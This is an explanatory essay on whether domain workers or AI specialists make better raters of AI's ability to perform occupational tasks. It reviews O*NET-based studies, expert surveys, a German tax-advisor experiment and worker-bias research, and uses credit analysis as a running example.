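# Who should judge what AI can do: domain workers and AI developers as raters of AI task capability

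## What raters are asked to judge, and what they need to know

Many estimates of how much work AI could take over rest on people's opinions about tasks. Researchers show raters a list of tasks that people do in their jobs and ask whether an AI system could do each one. The raters may be computer scientists, programmers who use AI every week, or people who do the job themselves, and they usually get very little information about each task. For credit analysts, who advise banks and other lenders on whether a borrower is likely to repay, one item begins "Analyze credit data and financial statements to determine the degree of risk", and the rest of the description does little more than specify that this is the risk of lending the money.

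To judge whether AI can do a credit analysis, a rater needs to know what a good one involves and what current AI systems can do. Few people know both well. Much of the argument over who should do the rating is about which gap in knowledge makes the ratings worse.

The sentence about credit data comes from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. O*NET calls these one-sentence descriptions of work task statements, and its *Task Statements* file holds 18,838 of them, each tied to a single occupation. A task is "core" if it scores at least 67% on relevance and at least 3.0 on average importance, and "supplemental" otherwise. Job holders and occupational experts supply the underlying data, which covered 912 occupations as of August 2026, according to the database's *What's New?* page (2026).

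A task statement describes the work only briefly. The neighbouring entries on O*NET OnLine's *Credit Analysts* page give more detail. Analysts compute financial ratios, compare a firm's liquidity and credit history with those of similar firms in the same industry and area, assess the quality of its management, and write up the case for a loan committee. An experienced analyst knows which steps are hard and when to distrust a healthy-looking balance sheet, while an outsider may picture a spreadsheet exercise. Even two credit analysts may picture different things, since the same statement covers a credit card application and a loan to a shipping company. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, surveyed workers and developers about 171 tasks and noted that the statements are ambiguous enough for raters to interpret them differently.

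Raters who lack context can misjudge tasks badly. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou and colleagues had people label general work activities, mostly without telling them which occupations the activities belonged to. One activity, "Execute sales or other financial transactions", applies both to a casino cage worker, who cashes checks for gamblers across a counter, and to an online merchant, who handles transactions entirely on a computer. Eloundou and colleagues point out that a single label can't be right for both.

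Knowledge of AI goes out of date much faster than knowledge of lending. *The Delegation Divide* (2026), an index of how much work people could hand over to AI agents, therefore specifies the technology in its instructions to raters. Raters are to assume publicly available agents as of October 2026, which can browse the web, run code, operate a desktop, handle files, and work alone on jobs that take a person several hours. A rater who instead pictured a chatbot they tried in 2023 would be rating a different technology. Ratings also go out of date. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) found that policy studies were still building on the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, which describe what a language model could do in early 2023.

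Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, reviewed 19 studies of AI's effect on work, 16 of which used the O\*NET database. They describe a dilemma in which people who know the job may not understand AI well enough to give valid ratings, while people who know AI may not understand the job. Eloundou and colleagues used annotators who knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, and they wrote that good labels would require people who do the work or know it in depth. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 workers instead. They warned that workers may have seen little of what current AI can do, so they added 52 AI experts to supply that knowledge.

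*Domain workers* are people who do or have done the job. *AI researchers* are trained in AI methods, and *AI developers* hold technical jobs and build with AI or use it often. *AI specialists* covers both groups. The word "developer" can mislead. Ranjit and colleagues required their developers to work in a non-manager technical role and use AI at least once a week, which includes many programmers who have never built an AI system. Shao and colleagues recruited 52 experts who were doctoral researchers and practitioners with experience developing AI agents.

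### Why ask people at all

The obvious alternative is to give the task to an AI system and judge the output, but this is slow and expensive. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on realistic professional work, experts in the relevant occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work on a subset of 220 tasks, and each comparison took them over an hour on average. At that rate, a single comparison for each of the 18,838 task statements would take one full-time expert more than nine years, not counting the work of turning each one-line statement into a realistic assignment with real files.

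Many tasks also have no answer key. A borrower can default after an excellent credit analysis or repay on time after a sloppy one, and the outcome isn't known for years. So even direct testing usually depends on a person judging whether the result is good enough, and the experts in *GDPval* agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

Raters can make two kinds of judgement. In a *capability prediction*, the rater reads the task statement and judges whether AI could do the work. In an *output rating*, the rater grades something an AI system has produced. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 output ratings from experienced workers on more than 6,000 tasks, all limited to text-based work that a language model could attempt. Capability predictions require more knowledge of AI than output ratings do. A credit analyst grading a finished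 AI report doesn't need to know much about AI, because the report shows what the system did with that file. If the analyst has only the task statement, they have to imagine the report, and they need a fair idea of how current systems behave to do that accurately.

The first studies asked raters to predict which jobs could be automated. For *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 whole occupations as automatable or not, then trained a statistical model on those labels to cover 632 more. Later studies rated smaller units. Putka and colleagues recount that by 2018 Brynjolfsson and colleagues had asked people to rate 2,069 work activities for their suitability for machine learning. In 2023, *GPTs are GPTs* rated individual task statements, with people labelling some of them and GPT-4 labelling all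 19,265.

### Four different questions

Surveys have asked raters at least four different questions about whether AI could do a task, and the answers could easily differ for the credit task.

In its strict form, the question "Can AI do it?" is about the whole task. At the highest level of the scale in *The Delegation Divide*, an agent does everything to the standard of a competent worker, and the human only assigns the job and accepts the result. Under the instructions, raters judge what is technically feasible and set aside what employers do now. For the credit task, the rater decides whether an agent with the borrower's accounts and credit reports would return a risk assessment that a lender could use as it stands.

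*How much human help would it need?* Shao and colleagues asked workers "how much collaboration between you and the AI system would be needed", with five possible answers corresponding to the levels of their Human Agency Scale. Suppose a rater thinks an agent would handle the ratios and the comparison with similar firms, but would need an analyst to judge whether the owner's explanation for last year's losses holds up. That rater would choose an answer near the middle of this scale, but would answer no to the strict version of "can AI do it?"

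*Would it save time?* Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as "exposed" if access to a language model, or to software built on one, would cut the time it takes a person by at least half at equal quality. Equal quality meant that whoever receives the work wouldn't notice or care that AI had helped. An analyst who still makes every judgement but no longer has to copy figures out of annual reports might well reach the 50% mark, so AI can save enough time on a task without being able to do all of it. In practice, the two may be more closely related. In their own validation labelling, the researchers found that the 50% mark corresponded closely to whether the software could do the core of a task or nearly all of it. But they had designed the question themselves, and other raters may not apply it the same way.

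Whether AI should do a task is also a question of preferences, law and responsibility. Shao and colleagues asked workers how much they would want an AI system to do a task for them if it could do it completely. A lender may want a named person to answer for a bad loan, however good the AI's analysis is. In *The Delegation Divide*, raters record separately whether the law, a licence or professional liability requires a human to do the work or sign it off.

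Raters find it hard to keep that last question separate. Eloundou and colleagues found that both their human annotators and GPT-4 tended to have trouble with tasks where a regulation or norm calls for human judgement or empathy, such as making decisions or counselling. A rater who answers "no" to such a task may mean that the AI would fail, or that it shouldn't be allowed to try.

A survey's wording can also cause this confusion. Shao and colleagues treat workers' answers about collaboration as the level of involvement workers *desire*, but the question asks how much would be *needed*. A worker who picks "considerable" could mean that the technology is limited or that they want to stay involved, and the rating alone doesn't show which.

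*AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the usual measures because they cover only whether automation is feasible and leave out the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine whether and how fast it is adopted. That seems right as a warning against reading these ratings as job forecasts, but it is a poor reason to let raters combine feasibility and all these other factors in one answer. Laws and technology can change independently, so anyone updating the estimate later needs to know which of them the rater had in mind.

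### Agreement and accuracy

Suppose an AI system analyzes 100 loan files and 60 of the analyses are acceptable. Two panels of five raters, who haven't seen the result, guess how many are acceptable.

| Panel | Guesses | Average | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close agreement | 88, 90, 90, 91, 91 | 90 | 30 too high |
| Wide disagreement | 30, 45, 60, 75, 90 | 60 | 0 |

The panel in close agreement has high *reliability*: if someone swapped in five other raters of the same kind, the answer would hardly move. It has low *validity*, which is the match between the ratings and what AI systems can in fact do. Its members have a *shared bias*, an error that runs in the same direction across the whole group. Perhaps they all build AI systems and none has ever had to defend a loan to a committee. (The bias could just as well run the other way, if they were all credit analysts who last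 tried AI three years ago.)

The panel in wide disagreement looks much worse from the outside. Four of its five members are wrong by at least 15 files, but two guess too low and two too high, and the errors cancel. There's some luck in that, because five other raters from the same scattered population would probably not average exactly 60. If the raters err independently, the expected squared error of a panel's average is

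b² + s²/n

where b is the shared bias, s² is the variance of individual guesses around their group's average, and n is the number of raters. For the scattered panel, take b as 0 and estimate s² from the five guesses, which gives about 560. With five raters the typical error of the average is then around 11 files, and with fifty it falls to around 3. For the panel in close agreement, s² is tiny and b is 30. Five raters miss by about 30, and so do five thousand.

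Putka and colleagues make the same point about real ratings, that averaging can reduce the errors peculiar to each rater but can't supply knowledge that the raters lack. Mixing workers with AI specialists may help if their biases run in opposite directions, but there is no guarantee that they do or that they are the same size.

Outside a made-up example, nobody knows the true figure. Researchers can always compute how well raters agree but can seldom check whether the raters are right, so they can be tempted to treat agreement or consistency as accuracy. Frey and Osborne's study shows how easily this can happen. To test their labels, they trained their model on half of the 70 occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half. It scored nearly 0.9 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, and they took this as verification that their judgements were systematically and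 consistently related to the characteristics of the jobs. The score was good evidence of that but no evidence that the labels were true, since a group that consistently overrated computers would have produced labels just as easy to predict. Frey and Osborne do treat the labels as noisy measurements of an unknown truth, and they concede that one can judge whether an occupation is automatable only once it has been automated.

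The group labelled credit analysts, one of the 70 occupations, as automatable, and the model then gave the occupation a probability of 0.98. The United States still had 67,800 credit analysts in 2024, according to O*NET OnLine, but this doesn't show that the label was wrong. Osborne and Frey (2018) explained in *Automation and the future of work* that they had estimated what was technically possible over an unspecified number of years, and had not tried to predict how many jobs would be lost.

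## AI researchers and developers as raters

Machine-learning researchers labelled credit analysts as automatable, and many later studies have also asked "AI experts" or "AI developers" for ratings. These terms cover people who know quite different things. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note in their review that studies relying on experts differ in whom they ask, what they ask, and whether they ask about whole occupations or smaller units.

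Some studies choose specialists by their training or research. *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence* (Duckworth, Graham and Osborne, 2019) surveyed 156 academic and industry experts in machine learning, robotics and intelligent systems. Of these, 97% had academic experience in a relevant field, ranging from undergraduate to professor. Shao and colleagues recruited their 52 experts from institutions such as Stanford, MIT, Google and xAI. *GPTs are GPTs* relied on people who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models. Ranjit and colleagues chose raters by their jobs and how often they used AI.

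Depending on the study, a robotics professor, a contractor who reviews GPT-4's answers and a systems administrator who uses an AI assistant once a week could therefore all count as specialists. When they rate the credit analysis task, the professor may know which methods could work in principle, and the contractor may know how one company's model tends to go wrong. The administrator knows what AI is like to use, though mostly for systems administration. They may all be rating the task without ever having read a loan file.

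### The 2019 expert survey

Osborne's earlier study with Frey had asked about whole occupations at an unspecified future date. With Duckworth and Graham, he asked about single tasks and about technology that already existed, so the experts no longer had to forecast anything. Each expert saw five occupations and, for each one, the five tasks that O*NET rates as most important. The question was "Do you believe that technology exists today that could automate these tasks?" The experts could answer "unsure" or choose a point on a four-point scale:

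1. Not automatable today.
2. Mostly not automatable today, because a human does most of it.
3. Mostly automatable today, with a human still needed.
4. Completely automatable today.

The tasks came from 70 occupations, among them chief executives, lawyers, roofers and dishwashers. The researchers favoured occupations with many workers, reasoning that these would be familiar. That familiarity is weak, because most people have watched a bartender at work without learning how to run a bar. The experts rated their confidence in their answers at about 68 on average, apparently out of 100.

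The survey produced 4,599 responses, or about 13 for each of the 350 tasks. (Twenty-five ratings from each of 156 experts would make only 3,900. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and perhaps some experts rated more than one set.)

Duckworth and colleagues used a statistical method called Independent Bayesian Classifier Combination to combine a dozen answers into one label. It compares each expert's answers with everyone else's and estimates how much each answer from that expert reveals about the true label. An expert who picks "completely automatable" for nearly every task will have little influence when they pick it again. The researchers preferred this to a simple average, which would treat the four categories as evenly spaced numbers. But the method weights experts by how they agree with one another, so it can discount an eccentric rater but can't detect a mistake that most of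 the panel share. For example, if most of the experts wrongly thought that credit analysis was just arithmetic, the method would treat an expert who knew otherwise from working in a bank as unreliable.

### Extending the ratings to other work

O*NET listed roughly 20,000 tasks at the time, too many for the experts to rate, so Duckworth and colleagues trained a model to predict how the experts would have rated the rest.

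They first converted the task labels into labels for O*NET's broader *work activities*, which several occupations may share. They averaged the labels of the tasks within each activity and rounded the result to the nearest half point. According to the workshop version of the paper, this labelled 314 activities and left 1,753 unlabelled.

Next they described every activity in numbers. O*NET scores each occupation from 1 to 5 on 35 skills, 33 areas of knowledge and 52 abilities, 120 scores in all. They gave each task its occupation's scores. For each activity, they then averaged the scores of its tasks, giving more weight to tasks that were more important to their occupation and to the activity.

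The model itself was a *Gaussian process*, a method that predicts an unknown value from known values at similar points. Here it assumes that activities with similar profiles are about equally easy to automate. It measures the similarity of two profiles x and x′ as

k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two sets of 120 numbers, ℓ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance, and σ² controls how much scores vary overall. Two identical profiles get the highest possible value, and the value falls towards zero as the profiles move apart. The researchers chose the ℓ and σ² that made the experts' labels most probable.

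For an unrated activity, the model gives the most weight to the rated activities with the closest profiles, and its estimate is more uncertain when few rated activities are similar. Because the labels are ordered categories, the model assumes that each activity has a hidden, continuous score and divides the scale with a series of cut-points, so that each interval corresponds to one label.

In this way the model gave "Route mail to correct destinations" a score of 3.82 and teaching humanities at a college 1.06, although the experts' labels covered neither activity. Credit analysts weren't among the 70 occupations either. Unless they shared an activity with one of the 70, the model had to estimate their score from jobs with similar profiles, perhaps insurance underwriters, who were on the list.

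A weakness of the second step is that it gives every task the numbers of its occupation. Two of a lawyer's tasks, presenting evidence in court and interpreting a regulation for a client, therefore get the same numbers. The model can distinguish them only if the corresponding activities also occur in other occupations. The study was meant to replace judgements about jobs with judgements about tasks, but its model still relied on descriptions of jobs.

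The Gaussian process's predictions were only modestly better than a crude guess. Duckworth and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it fell within half a point of the experts' combined label, which is generous on a scale from 1 to 4. The Gaussian process was correct 64.5% of the time. Guessing the average score for every activity was correct 57.5% of the time and beat two of the more elaborate models they tried. These figures measure how well a model reproduces the experts' opinions. The researchers did not test whether the scores identify activities that machines already do, which they left for future work.

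### The annotators of *GPTs are GPTs*

Four years later, the human labels in *GPTs are GPTs* came from a much narrower group. Eloundou and her three co-authors labelled many of the tasks and activities themselves, including the activities that clearly required physical work. Contracted annotators labelled the remaining activities and some of the tasks. These annotators had reviewed output from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as part of OpenAI's alignment work, which aims to make models behave as people intend. The paper names five annotators but doesn't give the total.

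These annotators may not have been AI researchers or developers in the usual sense, but they had relevant experience that a doctorate in robotics does not provide. They had seen what the models produced when people gave them work, including output from a model just released to the public.

It's hard to say how reliable their labels were, because the paper reports no figure for how often two human annotators agreed. Its agreement rates compare the human labels with labels from GPT-4. On whether a language model alone could halve the time a task takes, people and GPT-4 agreed on 80.8% of labels. That sounds high, but both said "no" to most tasks. People labelled 15% of tasks as exposed in this sense and GPT-4 labelled 14%, so if both had handed out their labels at random at those rates, they would still have agreed about 75% of the time:

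0.15 × 0.14 + 0.85 × 0.86 ≈ 0.75

The correlation between the two sets of labels was only 0.22. Agreement was much higher on a broader measure that also counted tasks where extra software built on the model could halve the time needed. On this measure, people labelled 47% of tasks as exposed and GPT-4 labelled 56%. Agreement was 82.1%, compared with about 50% expected by chance, and the correlation was 0.65. These figures may overstate the agreement, since the researchers had adjusted GPT-4's instructions to bring its answers closer to a sample of their own labels.

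Eloundou and colleagues warned that their annotators' lack of occupational experience could bias judgements of how reliable and effective language models would be in unfamiliar jobs, though they didn't say in which direction. They treated the labels as one source among several and regarded neither the human nor the GPT-4 labels as definitive.

### Developers recruited online

Ranjit and colleagues found their 197 developers on Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. The developers lived in the United States and had to use AI at least once a week. They worked in coding, technical writing or systems administration, mainly in engineering or research functions. Most had jobs in software, data, IT infrastructure or machine-learning engineering. Each developer rated ten tasks, and at least three developers rated each task.

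The paper calls this group AI practitioners and says their backgrounds indicate that they were building or maintaining AI-driven systems. Many probably were, but the screening rules didn't require it. Ranjit and colleagues acknowledge that "AI developers" on Prolific are a mixed group and that the sample may not cover the full range of roles in the industry.

The developers also didn't rate what AI can do. They answered twelve questions about the traits they would give an AI system that helps with the task, such as whether it should be polite or straightforward, strict or tolerant, imaginative or practical. A final question, based on the Human Agency Scale, asked about human involvement. A developer can want an AI system for credit analysis to be strict without judging whether it would get the analysis right. The developers agreed with one another moderately well (an intraclass correlation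 of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they were agreeing about design preferences, so the figure isn't evidence that developers rate AI capability reliably.

### What specialists may lack

The most obvious gap is knowledge of the work behind the one-line description. In the 2019 survey, the experts' combined label for the activity "position construction forms or molds" was 4, completely automatable. The Gaussian process predicted 2.80. Duckworth and colleagues suggested that the model might be correcting an unreasonable belief, because the work is simple in theory but conditions on a building site keep changing. (The model is no reliable referee, though. It also gave a low score to processing customers' bills and payments, which software was already doing.)

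The instructions for *GPTs are GPTs* have a similar problem. Annotators had to imagine that they were a worker "with an average level of expertise" in the job, but most of them had no such experience. For negotiating purchases or contracts, *GPTs are GPTs* suggested that each side write down its point of view and let a language model resolve the dispute, though it conceded that many people would have to accept the new tool. An experienced buyer might object that negotiators rarely write down the highest price they would pay.

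People with the right job experience are hard to find, even for checking labels. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) presents an index of occupations' exposure to AI. The researchers asked four people and three language models to choose between the index's label and a benchmark's label on tasks where the two differed. They did not treat the results as evidence, because they had picked tasks that general annotators would find easy to relate to and cases where the index's label had a visible advantage. They wrote that a sound test would sample the disputed tasks at random and use annotators with experience in the occupations concerned.

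Specialists may also lack independence. Three of the four researchers who wrote *GPTs are GPTs* worked at OpenAI, the contracted annotators had reviewed its models, and the instructions were to consider the company's most powerful language model. People who work on a product may overrate it because they believe in it or their employer gains from its reputation. But they may also have seen more of its failures than outsiders have, and a company that worries about regulation might prefer modest estimates of how many jobs its product affects. The paper doesn't compare labels from people inside and outside the company, so it gives no evidence of bias in either direction. Agreement between the human labels and GPT-4's can't show whether the human labels are biased, since OpenAI built that model too.

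The 2019 survey was less likely to be skewed by a single employer's interests. Its responses came from 33 countries, and most participants had backgrounds in computer science, machine learning or robotics. AI researchers as a group could still overrate their own field, or be unusually aware of its unsolved problems.

The third gap is up-to-date knowledge of AI. Academic experience doesn't guarantee it, since a specialist in robot navigation may know little more about the latest language models than a lawyer does. Requiring raters to use AI every week comes closer to ensuring it, but a developer who uses AI only to write code learns little about how it handles a borrower's accounts. Clear instructions can make up for some of the missing knowledge. For example, *GPTs are GPTs* had its annotators assume a model that could take in about 2,000 words and had no facts from the past year unless someone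 supplied them.

The same instructions also asked annotators to consider software that might not exist yet. The share of tasks that people labelled as exposed rose from 15% with the language model alone to 47% with such software included, so about two-thirds of the exposed tasks depended on what software annotators could imagine. AI specialists are probably good at imagining a program that collects a borrower's records and drafts a risk assessment, but a credit analyst is more likely to know whether the records exist in a form the program could use.

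Ratings can become outdated quickly, even for work that specialists know well. In the 2019 study, programming and technology design were among the features that most reduced an activity's predicted automatability. Duckworth and colleagues remarked that their experts were either relatively safe from automation or wrong about themselves. But in 2023, *GPTs are GPTs* found, using human labels, that occupations that relied on programming skills were more exposed. The two studies asked different questions and the technology had changed a lot, so the earlier experts may have been right when they answered. Ignorance of the job probably doesn't explain the reversal, since many of those experts must have written programs themselves.

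## Domain workers as raters

If AI specialists know too little about other people's jobs, the natural remedy is to ask the people who do them. A credit analyst, for example, knows which reports a loan committee sends back for more work. But the analyst may know little about current AI, and may have personal reasons to prefer a particular answer about what it can do.

### What task lists leave out

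A Stanford project gives some idea of how much workers know that O*NET doesn't contain. *TaskNet* (Wang, Haupt and colleagues, 2026) built new task lists for six occupations from interviews with 132 workers about their everyday work. *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes the steps. The interviews produced 2,726 reports of tasks, about 20 per worker. The researchers' software standardized these and merged them into 202 statements, which analysts at the O*NET Center accepted. Another 318 people in the same occupations then rated how relevant and important the tasks were.

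Of TaskNet's 202 statements, 79 had no counterpart in O*NET and 58 refined an existing description. The researchers then took reports from workers whose interviews they hadn't used and counted how many of the reported tasks each list covered. TaskNet covered 89% and O*NET 79%. O*NET therefore already described most of what these workers did, and many of the new statements are probably rare tasks or finer divisions of familiar ones. The check may have slightly favoured TaskNet, because it used the same kind of material that had gone into the list. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026) also reports a comparison with the activities that employers list in job postings, of which TaskNet covered 72.5% and O*NET 70.2%.

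The interviews had gaps too. TaskNet matched only 75% of the 118 tasks that O*NET lists for the six occupations. Some of the roughly 30 unmatched tasks may be obsolete or rare, while others may be so routine that nobody thought to mention them.

O*NET also collects information from job holders, so a failure to ask workers can't explain all the missing tasks. Work varies from one employer to the next, and it can change before anyone updates the description. In a research post cited by EconoTimes, Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to help train AI models, attributes five new or altered tasks to AI adoption. They include designing prompts and evaluating AI systems in software engineering, and reviewing AI-written legal material.

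With the new lists, the researchers' estimates of exposure to AI rose for some occupations and fell for others. For example, suppose O*NET lists ten tasks for an occupation and raters label six of them as exposed, which gives 60%. If interviews add four tasks, the figure rises to 71% if all four are exposed and falls to 43% if none are, even though the raters' answers about the original ten tasks haven't changed.

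For someone rating a single task, details missing from the task statement matter more than tasks missing from the list. The 318 workers in the TaskNet study rated relevance and importance, not what AI could do, so the study doesn't show whether workers are better judges of AI. It does support the narrower claim that workers know things about the work that a rater with only the official list would miss.

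One such thing is the step nobody asked for. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI agents on simulated tax work, includes a client called Anna who moved out of her condo in August 2024. She asks whether she would pay less tax by closing the sale in October 2026 or in January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't tell her that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, because the owner must have lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. An outsider would probably accept the agent's answer, since it gets the question right. A tax professional knows that sales fall through and would expect the warning. (Surge AI sells data and tests to AI developers and chose this case itself, so it illustrates a kind of error without showing how common it is.)

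Exceptions are also hard to see from outside an occupation. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, asked German tax advisors why they were still hiring clerks for work that software could in principle do. A frequent answer was that tax advice is a "people's business", in which clients want personal explanations and confidentiality. One example in the paper is "shoebox accounting", where a client hands over a year's receipts in a box for somebody else to sort. A rater who reads "bookkeeping" may picture only tidy digital records. Part of the advisors' answer, though, is about what clients like. Workers know what a client or manager will accept, and their ratings will include that knowledge unless the question separates it from what AI can do.

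### How much workers know about AI

The same German survey provides some of the clearer evidence that people in a profession rate its automation potential lower than outside experts do. Brüll and colleagues emailed the tax advisors on Germany's official register, at more than 80,000 addresses, between November 2024 and April 2025. After removing retired, inactive and implausible respondents, they had 1,736 left, or about 2% of the addresses. Three-quarters were self-employed, and the median firm had nine employees. Nearly all were tax advisors, so they rated their own job as domain workers and their clerks' job as employers.

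Respondents estimated what percentage of the core activities in four tax occupations could be automated as of 2024. The researchers compared these estimates with figures from the Job-Futuromat, a tool from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency that relies on expert analysis of tasks. In an experiment, a quarter of the respondents then saw an animated chart that placed their estimates for all four occupations beside the expert figures. Two other groups saw the expert figures for only two occupations, either clerks and assistants or advisors and auditors, and a control group saw only its own answers. Everyone then entered a new estimate on a fresh screen.

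| Occupation | Expert benchmark | Respondents who started below it | Average rise after seeing all four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | 99.3% | 13.1 points |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 93.9% | 12.2 points |
| Tax advisor | 62% | 97.7% | 9.1 points |
| Auditor | 57% | 89.1% | 9.3 points |

The 99.3% for tax clerks means very little, although it looks like the worst failure. Nobody can answer more than 100%, so anyone who thought that even one activity still needed a person counted as below the benchmark. The figure for tax advisors is more meaningful, because respondents could have answered well above 62% and almost nobody did.

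Brüll and colleagues conclude that the profession systematically underestimates automation. That follows only if the benchmark is right, and the way the Job-Futuromat calculates it leaves room for doubt:

automatability = (core tasks that can be automated ÷ all core tasks) × 100

The score counts every core task equally, on the assumption that people perform each one equally often. If a tax assistant has ten core tasks and software can do eight of them, the score is 80%. But if the other two, say explaining a tax bill to a client and answering queries from the tax office, take up half the week, software can do only half of the work. An experienced tax advisor who answers "50%" on that basis would agree with the experts about every task and still be counted as underestimating automation.

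The benchmark also depends on a list of tasks, as O*NET-based estimates do, so it misses any work the list leaves out. It puts clerks at 100% because nearly every task on the official German list has a software equivalent. Brüll and colleagues note that the figures measure technical feasibility and don't predict how many jobs will disappear.

Limited knowledge of AI is a poor explanation for the low ratings of clerks' work, even though many respondents had little experience with it. In firms with up to three employees, more than two-thirds said they never used generative AI, as did 39% in firms with more than 11 employees. But clerks do bookkeeping, payroll and VAT filings, which ordinary accounting software supported before generative AI arrived. Tax advisors presumably know that software better than most people do, and may know how much work it still leaves for the clerk.

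The respondents also ranked the four occupations in nearly the same order as the experts, but disagreed with them about what share of the work AI could do. The disagreement matters a great deal to a researcher who wants to estimate that share, but hardly at all to one who wants to know which jobs are most open to automation.

In the experiment, the control group's estimates barely changed, while the group that saw all four benchmarks raised its estimates by 9 to 13 points. Respondents who saw figures only for advisors and auditors also raised their estimates for clerks and assistants. Estimates that change this easily probably weren't firmly held. But the new estimates aren't necessarily better, because respondents may have moved towards the figures just because they came from an official institute. Their estimates changed least for tax advisors, the job most of them held. They may have resisted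 because they knew that job best or because they had the most at stake in it, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Earlier work by Lergetporer and colleagues, which Brüll and colleagues cite, found that workers underestimate how far their own occupations can be automated. Both studies found a gap in the same direction, but both used the Job-Futuromat as their benchmark, so any faults in it would affect both results.

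Workers who use AI can judge from experience how much time it saves them, but these judgements are also hard to check. Brüll and colleagues describe a Danish study by the economists Humlum and Vestergaard, who linked survey answers from workers in AI-exposed occupations to administrative records. Chatbot use was widespread and saved time, yet two years after ChatGPT's release the researchers found no measurable change in working hours or earnings, and ruled out effects as small as 2%. The workers may have overestimated their savings. Or the savings may have been real but gone into other work, since an analyst who finishes a report early usually starts on the next one.

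### Fear of job loss and dislike of a task

Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI may underrate what it can do, either to reassure themselves or to avoid encouraging their employer to replace them. They may also overrate it, because fear could make them more likely to believe exaggerated claims about AI.

The German survey gives some reason to doubt that low ratings reflect fear. Most of the respondents were self-employed, so no employer could replace them with software, and many stood to gain from automating their clerks' work. After seeing the expert figures, they expected profits to grow by 2.6 percentage points more than they otherwise would have, with no measurable change in their plans to hire or dismiss staff. Yet nearly all of them had initially rated AI below the benchmark. They could have feared losing clients to software, but German law limits that danger by reserving certain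 filings for licensed advisors. To detect the motive properly, a survey would need workers to report both how secure they feel and what they think AI can do, on tasks where somebody had already tested the AI.

Dislike of a task, by contrast, is likely to raise workers' ratings of AI's ability to do it. In the survey by Shao and colleagues, the most common reasons workers gave for wanting automation were freeing time for higher-value work (69.4%), making tasks less repetitive (46.6%) and improving the quality of the work (46.6%) (Stanford, 2025). These are good reasons to want automation, but they would bias capability ratings if wanting to be rid of a task also made AI seem better at it.

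For *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) recruited 202 US workers on Prolific, who gave 620 ratings of 171 mainly computer-based tasks from their own occupations. Five questions, adapted from the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs", measured how pointless each task felt. Workers said, for example, whether they did the task only for the sake of bureaucracy or appearances, and whether "nothing important would change" if they stopped. The answers correlated strongly enough for the researchers to combine them into one score.

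The more pointless workers found a task, the more they wanted AI to do it and the less they thought it needed their own involvement. An increase of one standard deviation in the pointlessness score was associated with an increase of 0.39 points, on a five-point scale, in how much they wanted AI to do the task. It was also associated with a decrease of 0.216 points (95% confidence interval 0.130 to 0.303) on the Human Agency Scale question, which asked about their involvement.

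Ghia and colleagues take this as a sign that workers' wishes line up with what they believe is feasible. That is plausible, because the high-scoring tasks tended to be routine, such as "Process loan applications", and routine work may well be both duller and easier to automate. The low-scoring tasks involved decisions or coordinating people, such as planning fundraising events.

But the statistical model weakens this explanation. Ghia and colleagues included the task as a fixed effect, which normally means that the model compares workers who rated the same task, so differences between loan processing and fundraising can't produce the result. So of two people who process loan applications, the one who finds the task more pointless also tends to think that AI would need less help with it. Their work could still differ. One may handle standard applications that a computer has almost decided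 already, while the other handles the difficult ones. If so, both could be right about their own version of the task.

The other reading is that workers' wish to be rid of a task affects their judgement. A worker who believes that nothing would change if they stopped doing a task won't mind much if an AI does it badly, so they'll honestly see less need for a person to help. Workers' stated preferences about AI behaviour fit this account. For the tasks they found most pointless, they favoured fast and simple AI and cared less about explanations or extreme precision. Ghia and colleagues point out that tasks which feel meaningless may serve compliance or accountability. A bank's compliance department, for example, might set a higher standard for the same work.

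Their data can't show which reading is correct, because they measured perceived feasibility, not technical feasibility. Finding out would require giving the tasks to an AI and checking whether the workers who found the tasks pointless had predicted its performance better or worse than their colleagues.

Even if the whole effect were bias, it would be modest. Moving from one standard deviation below the average to one above lowers the rating by 0.43 points, less than half a level on the five-level scale. But if almost everyone in an occupation dislikes the same paperwork, any resulting bias is shared, and a larger panel won't remove it.

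### Domain workers who already use AI

Some domain workers already use AI in their jobs. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a nationally representative sample of US workers how they used generative AI at work. They found use across many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers had adopted it. Scores of how exposed a task or occupation is to AI explained only part of the variation. Two credit analysts who do almost identical work may therefore have very different ideas of what AI can do if one uses it on loan files every day and the other never has.

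This affects how far anyone can trust a small panel. Suppose 40% of credit analysts use generative AI and a researcher picks three at random to rate each task. The chance that none of the three uses it is

0.6³ ≈ 0.22

and the chance that all three do is 0.4³, or about 0.06. More than a quarter of the tasks would go to panels made up entirely of users or entirely of non-users. If the two groups give different ratings, then some of the apparent difference between tasks would really be a difference between panels. A researcher who records each rater's use of AI can at least check for this.

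How researchers recruit workers also matters, because AI use varies with firm size. Among the German tax firms, about 16% of the smallest used generative AI often or always, compared with nearly 24% of those with more than 11 employees. A sample drawn mainly from small practices would contain fewer experienced AI users, even though everyone in it knew the work.

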